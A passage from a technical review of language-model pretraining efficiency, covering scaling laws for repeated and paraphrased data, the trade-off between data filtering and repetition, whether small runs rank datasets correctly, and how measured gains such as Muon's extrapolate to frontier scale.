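For a model of 600 million parameters with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the ceiling for repetition is

$$\ln R^* = 10.93 - 0.42\ln 20 - 0.41\ln(6\times10^{8}) = 1.38$$

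so $R^*$ is about 4.0, and the 12-billion-token corpus can be worth at most 5 times its size. Reaching 90% of $R^*$ takes $2.3R^*$ extra passes, or about nine. Three extra passes, four in total, are worth 2.1 fresh corpora, for a total of 3.1. The same calculation at other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Repetition: maximum worth | Repetition: worth of four passes | Paraphrasing: maximum worth |
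|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 billion | 12.1 | 3.6 | 19.2 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 140 billion | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.03 |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 |

Each column expresses worth as a multiple of the fresh corpus. If the law held at these sizes, paraphrasing would not help a 7-billion-parameter model at this data ratio, and even unlimited repetition would be worth only 60% more fresh data to a 70-billion-parameter model.

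The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the data. If the 600-million-parameter value is held fixed and only $\sigma$ varies within its interval, the maximum worth of repetition at 70 billion parameters ranges from 1.3 to 1.75. The estimate also depends on which runs are included. The team dropped the 15 worst-fitting runs out of 356, and all 15 were small models. With those runs included, $\sigma$ for repetition is −0.63, outside the published interval.

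The evidence for a falling ceiling is also weaker than the formula makes it seem. In a test that predicted each repetition run from the others, the law's typical error was 2.0% of the loss, compared with 2.8% for a constant ceiling. Qin and colleagues also fitted the law to their 14-million and 30-million-parameter models and used it to predict the losses of the larger ones. The typical error was about 8%, or 0.24 at a loss of 3, and fell to about 5% when they added the 60-million-parameter runs.

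The law is useful for comparing data methods because, in these experiments, repeated and paraphrased runs with the same loss also did about equally well on benchmarks, even though models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

### Corpus size matters more than model size

In the table, the model and the corpus grow together, so it is easy to conclude that large models benefit less from derived data. Rearranging the formula separates the two effects:

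$$R^* = K\,D^{\rho}\,N^{\sigma-\rho}$$

For repetition, the exponent on $N$ is $-0.41 + 0.42 = 0.01$, so training a model ten times larger on the same corpus raises the ceiling by about 2%. A corpus ten times larger lowers it by 62%. For paraphrasing, the exponent on $N$ is 0.22, so a model ten times larger raises the ceiling by 66%, but a corpus ten times larger lowers it by 97%.

Under the law, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on only 12 billion fresh tokens could gain about as much from repetition as the 600-million-parameter model does, with the repeated corpus worth at most 5.2 times its size in fresh tokens. The larger model's ceiling in the table is only 1.6 almost entirely because it has 1.4 trillion fresh tokens.

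The near-zero exponent for repetition is uncertain. Taken separately, the intervals for $\rho$ and $\sigma$ would allow values from −0.40 to 0.36, but the two estimates are probably correlated, which would change that range. The law's main prediction is that repetition becomes less valuable as the corpus grows.

Batch size may explain part of that fall. Every run used batches of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. One pass over 12 billion tokens gives about 5,700 updates, but one pass over 200 million gives 95, and one over 30 million gives 14. In such short runs, the number of updates probably limits the loss more than the amount of text does, and repeated tokens add updates just as fresh ones do. Repeated text would then seem almost as useful as fresh text on small corpora and less useful on larger ones, even if the information in a repeated token stayed the same.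 Qin and colleagues acknowledge that batch size could affect $\eta$, but they didn't vary it. Kim and colleagues used batches one-eighth as large and found that smaller batches worked better on limited data.

### Megadocs and larger students

Distinguishing model size from corpus size helps to interpret a result that seems to contradict the law. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate extra training text from 164,000 web documents totaling about 200 million tokens. They then trained 300-million-parameter models on a mixture of the original and generated text.

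Their simplest method rewrote each document in the style of a Wikipedia article, up to 32 times. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to a token multiplier of 1.48, and had almost stopped improving by 32 versions. Two other methods turned the generated text into long documents, which the team calls megadocs. Joining all the versions of a document, with the original at the end, raised the multiplier to 1.64. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting generated reasoning that leads from each piece to the next raised it to 1.80. The baseline already used a tuned number of passes and strong weight decay, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition.

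The team then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same data. Each of the three methods improved loss by at least 0.06 more than it had at 300 million parameters. On the team's curve for converting loss into data, an extra improvement of 0.06 raises the multiplier by roughly 20%.

The megadocs result agrees in direction with the compute-data law. The experiment kept the corpus at 200 million tokens and made the model five times larger, and in that case the law also predicts a higher ceiling for paraphrasing, by a factor of $5^{0.22}$, or about 1.4. The experiment didn't test a larger corpus, where the law predicts that paraphrasing loses its value, so it doesn't show that synthetic data becomes more valuable at scale in general.

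Qin and colleagues' law and the megadocs experiments disagree badly on the maximum gain from paraphrasing. For a model with 300 million parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens, the law's constants imply that unlimited paraphrasing could add about 310 times the corpus. That figure can't be taken literally, because Qin and colleagues tried at most 16 paraphrases per document. It also implies that gains should continue far beyond 32 versions, but in the megadocs experiments the gains from simple rephrasing had nearly levelled off by that point.

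The result for larger students also has a weakness, because Kim and colleagues tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter runs only over a small grid. They argue that better tuning would probably make the difference between the two model sizes even larger. That would be true if the baseline at that size were already at its best, but if it also had room to improve, better tuning could shrink the difference.

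The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had also trained on trillions of tokens before it rewrote anything, so some of the saving may come from knowledge in its rewrites that isn't in the 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect. They cite an experiment by Kotha and colleagues in which the same Llama model trained on its own rephrasings of 1.3 million tokens of articles. Its accuracy on questions about the articles rose by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% when it trained repeatedly on the originals.

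In that experiment, text from a 1-billion-parameter generator was of little use and could even harm larger students, while a 70-billion-parameter generator was not much better than the 8-billion-parameter one. Qin and colleagues' paraphraser had only 1.7 billion parameters, so its text may have added little to what a student could learn from a large fresh corpus. This could explain part of the steep decline they measured for paraphrasing. Other groups have reported much larger benefits at scale. Qin and colleagues cite a speedup of 5 to 10 times from mixing in about 30% rephrased text, and a separate project that used rephrasing in training on trillions of tokens. But rewriting can also improve the quality of poor web pages, which is a different benefit from getting more use out of a corpus that is already good.

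### Evidence that larger corpora can be repeated more

The newest measurements of repetition show the opposite trend from the compute-data law. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 passes. They measured the value of repetition by comparing the loss of each repeated run with the losses of one-pass runs of the same model on fresh text.

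A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With eight passes, the value of a repeated token depended strongly on the number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. The average repeated token was worth nothing or did harm at 5 tokens per parameter, but was worth about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300. For a model of a given size, a larger corpus could therefore be repeated more often.

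A theoretical result for linear regression, a much simpler model, is consistent with this. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) show that, under their assumptions, the greatest benefit from repetition, measured as a multiple of the dataset size, grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples.

Chai and Xiong blame the disagreement with Qin and colleagues partly on the formula. A formula that counts repeated tokens as a smaller number of fresh ones can't describe a run in which repetition makes the model worse than a single pass would, which happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check. On their data, a formula of that kind had a typical error of 13%, compared with 3% for one with a separate penalty for repetition. Small errors in the fitted one-pass curve also become large errors in $\eta$.

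Weight decay may be just as important. Chai and Xiong used none, so their models could easily overfit small corpora. Qin and colleagues tuned it, with values up to 1.6, which would make repetition on small corpora much less harmful. Both groups' results may therefore be correct for their own training recipes.

Weight decay could also explain a disagreement about model size. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes over a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. Kim and colleagues, who used 200 million tokens and tuned weight decay, also found that larger models needed fewer passes (8 instead of 16), but the loss kept improving with model size.

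Both groups found that the best number of passes over the data stays nearly constant when the corpus grows in proportion to the model. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text, but fell from 3.1 to 2.5 on code. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best number stayed around 16, with a weight decay of about 0.8. Under the compute-data law, the number of passes needed to approach the ceiling should have fallen by more than half over Kim and colleagues' eightfold range of corpus sizes.

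A constant number of passes doesn't guarantee a constant saving, though. Chai and Xiong's penalty for repetition, in bits per byte of text, is

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(P-1)N}{D}$$

where $P$ is the number of passes, $D$ is the number of unique tokens and $N$ here includes the embedding parameters. If the model and the corpus grow together, the penalty stays the same. But the improvement that fresh data would have brought gets smaller, because the loss curve flattens. The same penalty therefore cancels a larger share of it.

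Under the fitted loss curve from the first worked example, four passes over a corpus with 20 unique tokens per parameter would be worth about 3.7 times the corpus at 600 million parameters and 2.6 times at 70 billion. The compute-data law gives 3.1 and 1.6. The loss-curve figures are only a rough guide because they combine two fits from different datasets and extrapolate both. Repetition loses value at scale under both formulas, which differ mainly in how quickly that happens.

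Large training runs often repeat only part of their data, which raises the loss less than repeating all of it. In another test, Chai and Xiong trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset repeated eight times. Compared with using only fresh web text, this raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and by 0.022 at 1.2 billion. Going through one section several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same repeats over the whole run.

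### What would settle the disagreement

The prediction that the fivefold saving persists is compatible with the compute-data law on small corpora, because the two use different baselines. Kim and colleagues compare a better recipe with a standard one that also repeats its data, whereas the compute-data law describes how repetition compares with a single pass. If repetition became less valuable at the same rate for both recipes, the multiplier between them could stay constant.

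That explanation is insufficient for large corpora. Under the law, the maximum value of repetition falls below 2.29 times the corpus beyond about 190 billion tokens, while 2.29 is Kim and colleagues' estimated saving for a single, well-regularized model. If the saving stayed at 2.29, some of it would have to come from using larger models. The rest of the fivefold saving comes from ensembling, which the law doesn't cover.

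To test how the value of repetition depends on corpus size, one could train a 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight passes on 1.6 billion unique tokens, and separately on 28 billion, retuning the batch size, learning rate and weight decay each time. One-pass runs on up to about 170 billion fresh tokens would be the baseline. The compute-data law predicts that eight passes would match one pass over 5.9 times as much fresh data for the smaller corpus, but only 3.6 times as much for the larger one. Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that this multiple would instead rise with corpus size. The largest repeated run would take about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier run.

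Testing the fivefold saving would take more compute, because the models have to grow with the corpus. A researcher could compare an ensemble of five 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on 1.6 billion tokens with five 16-billion-parameter models trained on 16 billion. If each model made 16 passes over its data, the larger ensemble would take about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of a $10^{26}$-operation run. The researcher would also have to tune the standard recipe just as carefully at both sizes, and on larger corpora, to measure how much data it needs to match the ensembles. A multiplier that stayed the same across that tenfold increase would be much stronger evidence that the saving persists than the existing curves, which rest on four corpus sizes and on models that nobody has trained.

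## How the value of filtered data changes with scale

Few laboratories train on raw web text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of tokens, but much of that is spam, navigation menus and boilerplate, and filters discard most of the archive. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open corpus, contains about 1% of the crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens.

Filtering raises the average quality of the text but shrinks the corpus. The smaller corpus doesn't matter in a small experiment, because the run uses only a fraction of the text that passes the filter. A large run can use up all the filtered text, and must then either repeat it or include lower-quality text.

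### One filter, two runs

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens. A strict filter keeps the best 10%, and each token it keeps is worth three raw ones. A looser filter keeps 30%, and each token is worth two raw ones. Suppose also that repeating text can add at most four times its original value, roughly the ceiling that Qin and colleagues' law gives for a 600-million-parameter model. One training run needs 0.5 trillion tokens (5% of the corpus), and another needs 30 trillion (three times the corpus).

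| Text used | Short run: worth in fresh raw tokens | Long run: passes | Long run: worth in fresh raw tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | 1.5 trillion | 30 | 15 trillion |
| Best 30% | 1.0 trillion | 10 | 27 trillion |
| Everything | 0.5 trillion | 3 | 26 trillion |

In the short training run, the strict filter has a token multiplier of 3 over raw text. In the long run, its multiplier is about 0.6, and the looser filter is slightly better than raw text. The strict filter loses its lead over raw text when a run uses about 1.5 times the tokens in the whole corpus, which is 15 passes over the text the filter keeps.

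The crossing point depends on the assumed values, but one exists whenever a filtered token is worth fewer than ten raw tokens. This is because enough passes over either the raw corpus or the filtered tenth yield five times the value of a single pass, and the raw corpus has ten times as many tokens.

### Filtered text repeated many times

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) showed that filtering improved CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, in short training runs but made them worse in long ones. The unfiltered data was 128 million captioned images from the web, and a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions fit best. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tasks than those trained on the unfiltered set. Beyond about 450 million examples,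 or 35 passes over the filtered set, models trained on the unfiltered set did better.

The best threshold for a similar filter also changed with scale. At 32 million examples, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but at 640 million the order reversed. These results don't transfer directly to language models because CLIP learns by comparing examples with one another. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset, so the team expected the reversal to come later with a larger pool.

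Filtered text can remain useful for training language models even when it is repeated many times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with RefinedWeb, a more loosely filtered corpus ten times its size. Its largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. With the usual weight decay, models trained for ten passes over a small sample of DCLM-Baseline averaged 0.489 across 22 tasks, compared with 0.550 for one pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523, which beat a single pass over RefinedWeb.

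That agrees with the worked example, where the strict filter still does better when training makes exactly one pass over the whole corpus. But Fang and colleagues expect a couple of passes over the looser corpus to work better once text is much scarcer than compute.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest, which only required a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the tokens. A filter that removed repetitive text kept 45.3%, one that selected English text kept 28.2%, the RefinedWeb rules kept 13%, and the DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept 2.1%. They trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters for many passes over the data, tuning the weight decay, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner English text.

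At 15 million parameters, models trained on the raw sample still did worse than those trained on four of the five filtered sets after 100 billion training tokens, and the gap showed no sign of closing. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the raw sample eventually did better than those trained on any of the filtered sets. This is surprising because nearly three quarters of the raw sample had failed the English filter, while all the test text was in English. However, the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which is very little for a billion-parameter model.

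The team suggests that a large enough model can process bad text in components that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, while small models lack the capacity to do this. To test the limits of this idea, they added web pages with the words of each page in random order. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. The only exception was the largest addition, eight times the size of the original sample, with which the model was still doing worse when training stopped.

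For a model of fixed size, raw text needs more passes to overtake filtered text as the corpus grows. At 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook the filtered RefinedWeb dataset after about one pass over a 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated both trends to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and estimated that raw text would overtake filtered text near $10^{30}$ operations, thousands of times more than today's largest training runs use.

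They reached that figure through two calculations that describe very different runs. One assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the crawl. The other assumes four passes, which implies about 170 trillion parameters. Their agreement therefore only weakly supports the figure. The calculations do suggest that laboratories will keep filtering for some time, though perhaps less strictly.

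### Looser filters without repetition

There may be a reason to loosen filters even when text is plentiful. Mizrahi and colleagues, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%, without repeating any text. The best share was 3% at $10^{20}$ operations and 30% at $10^{23}$. They summarised the trend as

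$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

where $F$ is the best percentage to keep and $C$ is training compute.

Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is within the range of current frontier runs and far below Mohri and colleagues' figure of $10^{30}$. The two figures have different starting points, because the formula describes a 6.3-trillion-token corpus that had already been cleaned and partly rephrased. But the runs behind the formula stopped at $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so even the 30% figure is an extrapolation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports similar experiments that showed no clear trend after accounting for noise, and attributes the disagreement to that extrapolation. The case for looser filters at scale is much stronger when the alternative is repeating the same data many times.

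In the same experiments, the data multiplier depended heavily on the test. Compared with no filtering, the benchmark-matched text had an average compute multiplier of 4.7, but this ranged from 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. On 39 other benchmarks that the selection hadn't targeted, models trained on this text did worse than models trained on DCLM-Baseline, so the 4.7 partly reflects how closely the text resembles the targeted benchmarks.

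### Better data against better models, 2019 to 2025

An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the contributions of data and model design to pretraining. It used one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, differed in architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger and was built with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

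They trained models with different combinations of corpus and recipe at five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations, looking for the best model size at each budget. Losses on different corpora aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At $10^{19}$ operations, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one had a compute multiplier of 12.0, while updating the recipe over the same period had a multiplier of 3.7.

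The gains from changing the recipe and the corpus looked mostly independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ operations, fixed effects for the recipe and the corpus together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains stacked fully, changing both would be equivalent to using about 44 times the compute (12.0 × 3.7), but the published result for changing both implies only about 15 times. Either the gains overlap more than they appeared to in the grid, or the measurements are noisy, and the grid had just one run per combination.

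The experimenters doubt that the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 holds for larger models. Bad text takes up capacity, which large models can spare more easily than small ones. Strict filtering would also force a frontier run to make dozens of passes over the remaining text, especially since companies now train some models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The comparison also includes advances in model design, many of which exist to make large runs possible. They keep gradients from exploding, save memory or handle long documents, and a run of $10^{19}$ operations gets almost no benefit from them.

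At the Chinchilla ratio, the largest compute budget in these runs covers only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even OpenWebText contains. The experiment therefore measured data quality when quantity hardly mattered, as in the short run in the worked example. The 12.0 could be too high or too low for longer runs. A strict modern filter would lose value in a longer run, but so would OpenWebText, which an 18-trillion-token run would have to repeat 2,000 times.

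The benchmark also favours certain kinds of text. The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and code, scored below OpenWebText, probably because OLMES questions are mostly in ordinary English prose. A coding test would have ranked the corpora differently. The experimenters also tuned only the learning rate, at five combinations of model size and data, and used OLMo-2's published settings for the newest recipe. They expect the true uncertainty in the model multipliers to be larger than their error bars. One newer recipe, GPT-NeoX, beat GPT-2 at smaller budgets but fell behind it at the largest.

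### What filters and rewriting do to the loss law

A data multiplier stays constant with scale only if the better data does not change the exponents or the floor of the loss law. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it changes them in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 versions of an English Common Crawl corpus, 14 by filtering and deduplication and 9 by having a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite the text. They trained more than 2,000 models on them, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and one pass over the data, and fitted the loss law separately for each version.

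All the fitted constants, including the exponents, differed between versions of the dataset. Among the filtered versions, a larger exponent, which makes the loss fall faster with scale, nearly always came with a larger coefficient, which makes the loss higher to begin with. The fitted curves therefore often crossed, and the best dataset at a small budget was frequently not the best at a large one. At the scale of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differed by a factor of up to 182 between versions.

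Deduplication had the largest effect. Removing exact copies left 83% of the text but, according to the fitted curves, reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. Removing near-copies as well reduced it by a factor of about 300.

Those figures are hard to believe. The fitted floor was 0.50 before exact deduplication and 0.05 after it, and a floor of 0.05 would make text almost perfectly predictable. At Llama 3.1's size and data budget, the fitted constants give a loss of about 3.05 before deduplication and 1.70 after it, and a third of that gap comes from the difference in floors. The team reports in an appendix that the standard formula put the floor below 0.1 for 59% of the pairs of training and test text. The general trends held under a more stable fitting method, which supports the claim that exponents change but not any particular hundredfold saving.

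Every model also used the same peak learning rate of 0.0003, regardless of size or dataset. This could account for some of the differences in exponents.

The results for rewriting look more reliable. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the fitted floors lay between 1.41 and 1.53, and the datasets ranked similarly on different test texts. Mixing rewritten and natural text worked better than using either alone, but the best proportion changed with compute, so a mixture tuned on a small model may be wrong for a large one.

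### Whether small runs rank datasets correctly

Even if the size of a data gain changes with scale, a small run might still show which dataset is better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) tested this with 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds, always at 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, it checked whether the corpus that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters on the ten OLMES benchmarks.

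Experiments with models of 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mistakes must have involved near-ties, where the choice hardly matters, because scores could vary by as much as 2 percentage points between runs that differed only by chance. But a laboratory choosing between two good corpora faces such close pairs, so it would probably choose correctly less than 80% of the time.

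The test covered a jump from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, which raises compute only about 44-fold if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. A frontier run uses ten million times as much compute as a run of $10^{19}$ operations.

Ardalani and colleagues recommend fitting curves over several model sizes and ranking datasets by the extrapolation, which in principle can predict when two datasets' curves will cross. In DataDecide, however, none of eight extrapolation methods gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. A better choice of measurement did help. Small models get hard questions wrong whatever they trained on, but the probability they assign to the correct answer still varies with the data. With measures based on that probability, Magnusson and colleagues correctly predicted the better dataset in more than 80% of pairs on several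 benchmarks, including two programming tests, using 0.01% of the compute of the large runs.

Some comparisons of training data use the same settings for every corpus at a given model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a mistake, because a company will tune its large model to whichever dataset it chooses. In the paper's test with a 125-million-parameter model, DCLM-Baseline did better than a more strictly deduplicated version at one ordinary learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

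They propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The reason comes from what a single update does to the test loss:

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ are the gradients on the training and test text, and $H$ describes the curvature of the test loss. At a very low learning rate, the first term dominates, and it depends on how well the two gradients align. At ordinary rates, the curvature term also matters and can reverse the ranking of two datasets.

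The team ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the ranking with one from larger models, of up to 1 billion parameters, tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, those correlations correspond to ranking about 78% and 88% of dataset pairs correctly. Choosing a dataset by the standard method could increase loss by more than 0.25, which is very large by the standards of optimizer comparisons.

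A low learning rate may work partly by favoring datasets that resemble the test text, since that resemblance makes the training and test gradients align. Ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures of parts of the Pile, and the main test used held-out text from the Pile. But a low learning rate also improved the rankings on nearly all the other benchmarks, so resemblance to the Pile can't be the whole explanation.

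Wang and colleagues used each text only once and leave repeated data as an open problem, so their method can't show when a strict filter will leave too little text for the full-size run. A small test can account for this shortage if it shrinks the corpus along with the model, as Mohri and colleagues did. Suppose a laboratory plans to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, and its strict filter leaves 4 trillion. It could train one billion-parameter model for five passes over 4 billion strictly filtered tokens and another for one pass over 20 billion tokens from a looser filter, tuning the weight decay for both. Because the value of repeated text may change with the size of the corpus, the laboratory would need to run the pair at two or three sizes and see whether the gap between their results grows or shrinks.

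## Extrapolating a measured gain to frontier scale

A lab that has measured a gain at two or three small model sizes needs a formula to extrapolate the trend to frontier scale. Several formulas can fit the small runs about equally well but give predictions that differ by a factor of two at frontier scale.

### How the multiplier changes with compute

Suppose that the loss above the floor $E$ is $bC^{-k}$ for the baseline and $b'C^{-k'}$ for the new method. The new method matches the baseline's loss with compute $C/f(C)$, so

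$$bC^{-k} = b'\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-k'}$$

Solving for the multiplier gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{b}{b'}\right)^{1/k'} C^{\,1-k/k'}$$

When the two exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the multiplier is the same at every budget. When the new method's loss falls more steeply ($k' > k$), the multiplier grows with compute. When it falls less steeply, the multiplier shrinks, and it drops below 1 once the two loss curves cross.

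Frontier runs use so much more compute than small tests that a slight difference in exponents matters a great deal. Suppose a method has a multiplier of 1.4 at $10^{20}$ operations:

| New method's exponent | $10^{20}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% higher than the baseline's | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Equal | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5% lower | 1.4 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

A small experiment can hardly detect a 5% difference in the exponent. On the loss curve from the first worked example, that difference changes the loss by only about 0.01 after a tenfold increase in compute.

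The formula also assumes that both methods have the same floor. If the baseline's floor is higher, the new method can reach losses that the baseline never will, and the multiplier becomes infinite at a finite budget. If the new method's floor is higher, its multiplier eventually falls to zero.

Other methods give a head start worth a fixed number of tokens, however long the run. Starting from weights copied from a smaller trained model might work this way. If the head start is worth 10 billion tokens, the token multiplier for a run of $D$ tokens is $(D + 10\text{ billion})/D$. That is 1.5 for a run of 20 billion tokens, 1.05 for 200 billion and 1.0006 for 18 trillion, so a frontier laboratory would gain almost nothing from the method.

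### Three forecasts for Muon

In the optimizer benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Muon was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. There are at least three ways to extrapolate those results to a model with 100 billion parameters.

The first is a power law in the multiplier. Its exponent is

$$p = \frac{\ln(1.4/1.1)}{\ln(1.2/0.13)} = 0.109$$

and the multiplier at 100 billion parameters is $1.1 \times (100/1.2)^{-0.109} = 0.68$. This is the formula derived above. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so the decline corresponds to an exponent for Muon about 5% lower than AdamW's.

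The second is a power law in the multiplier's excess over 1, which fell from 0.4 to 0.1. The exponent is $\ln 4/\ln(1.2/0.13) = 0.624$, and the multiplier is $1 + 0.1 \times (100/1.2)^{-0.624} = 1.006$. Muon would save more tokens in larger runs, but a shrinking share of the total.

The third is the constant multiplier of 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues found with better scaling of the hyperparameters.

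| Assumption | Multiplier at 100 billion parameters | Tokens Muon needs to match AdamW on 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in the multiplier | 0.68 | 2.9 trillion |
| Power law in the excess over 1 | 1.006 | 1.99 trillion |
| Constant | 1.4 | 1.4 trillion |

The benchmark can't distinguish between the first two curves. Each has two adjustable constants, so it can fit any two points exactly, leaving no error to compare. The curves are also close together between the two points. At 520 million parameters they predict multipliers of 1.20 and 1.17, a difference of at most about 0.003 in loss, which is too small for the benchmark to detect reliably.

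The measured speedup at 520 million parameters was about 1.3, above both curves. Most of the decline came between 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and the team searched less thoroughly for Muon's settings at the larger size. A smooth curve through the first and last points hides that change in procedure.

The forecast is also very sensitive to the last point. If the true multiplier at 1.2 billion parameters were 1.2 instead of 1.1, the first method would give 0.88 at 100 billion. If it were 1.05, the forecast would be 0.59. At the largest data budget, those corrections correspond to loss changes of only 0.004 and 0.002.

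Comparisons on larger models favour a constant multiplier or a slow decline. Lingle's runs at 4.7 billion parameters imply a token multiplier of roughly 1.27, while the two declining curves predict 0.95 and 1.04. Muon also still beat AdamW in NVIDIA's model with 8 billion active parameters. Neither comparison was fully tuned. A well-tuned pair of runs at 8 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter would be much more informative, since the three forecasts at that scale are 0.90, 1.03 and 1.4. Each run would take about $8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of a $10^{26}$-operation run.

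### The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated much further when they tried to identify which algorithmic changes had made pretraining more efficient. (The figures here come from the November 2026 revision of their paper.) An earlier statistical study of hundreds of published models had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

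They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, undid one modern change at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (how the model tracks word order) | 1.44 |
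| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

Removing four changes at once reduced efficiency less than their separate gains would predict. Multiplying those gains implies that the modern transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as a "retro" version without them, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted multiplier was 21.7 and the measured one was 7.9. The team suspects that the parts of a modern model work best together, so removing one does more damage than its absence did in an older design.

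The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The values of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across several model sizes. Individual training runs instead give 2.7 for the post-2017 changes, which is closer to 3.55, and 5.9 for the full path, which is even further below 21.7. Either way, a laboratory that wants to know the combined gain from several changes has to train a model with all of them.

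The team then compared the modern transformer, the retro transformer and the LSTM at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each budget:

| Model | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
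| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

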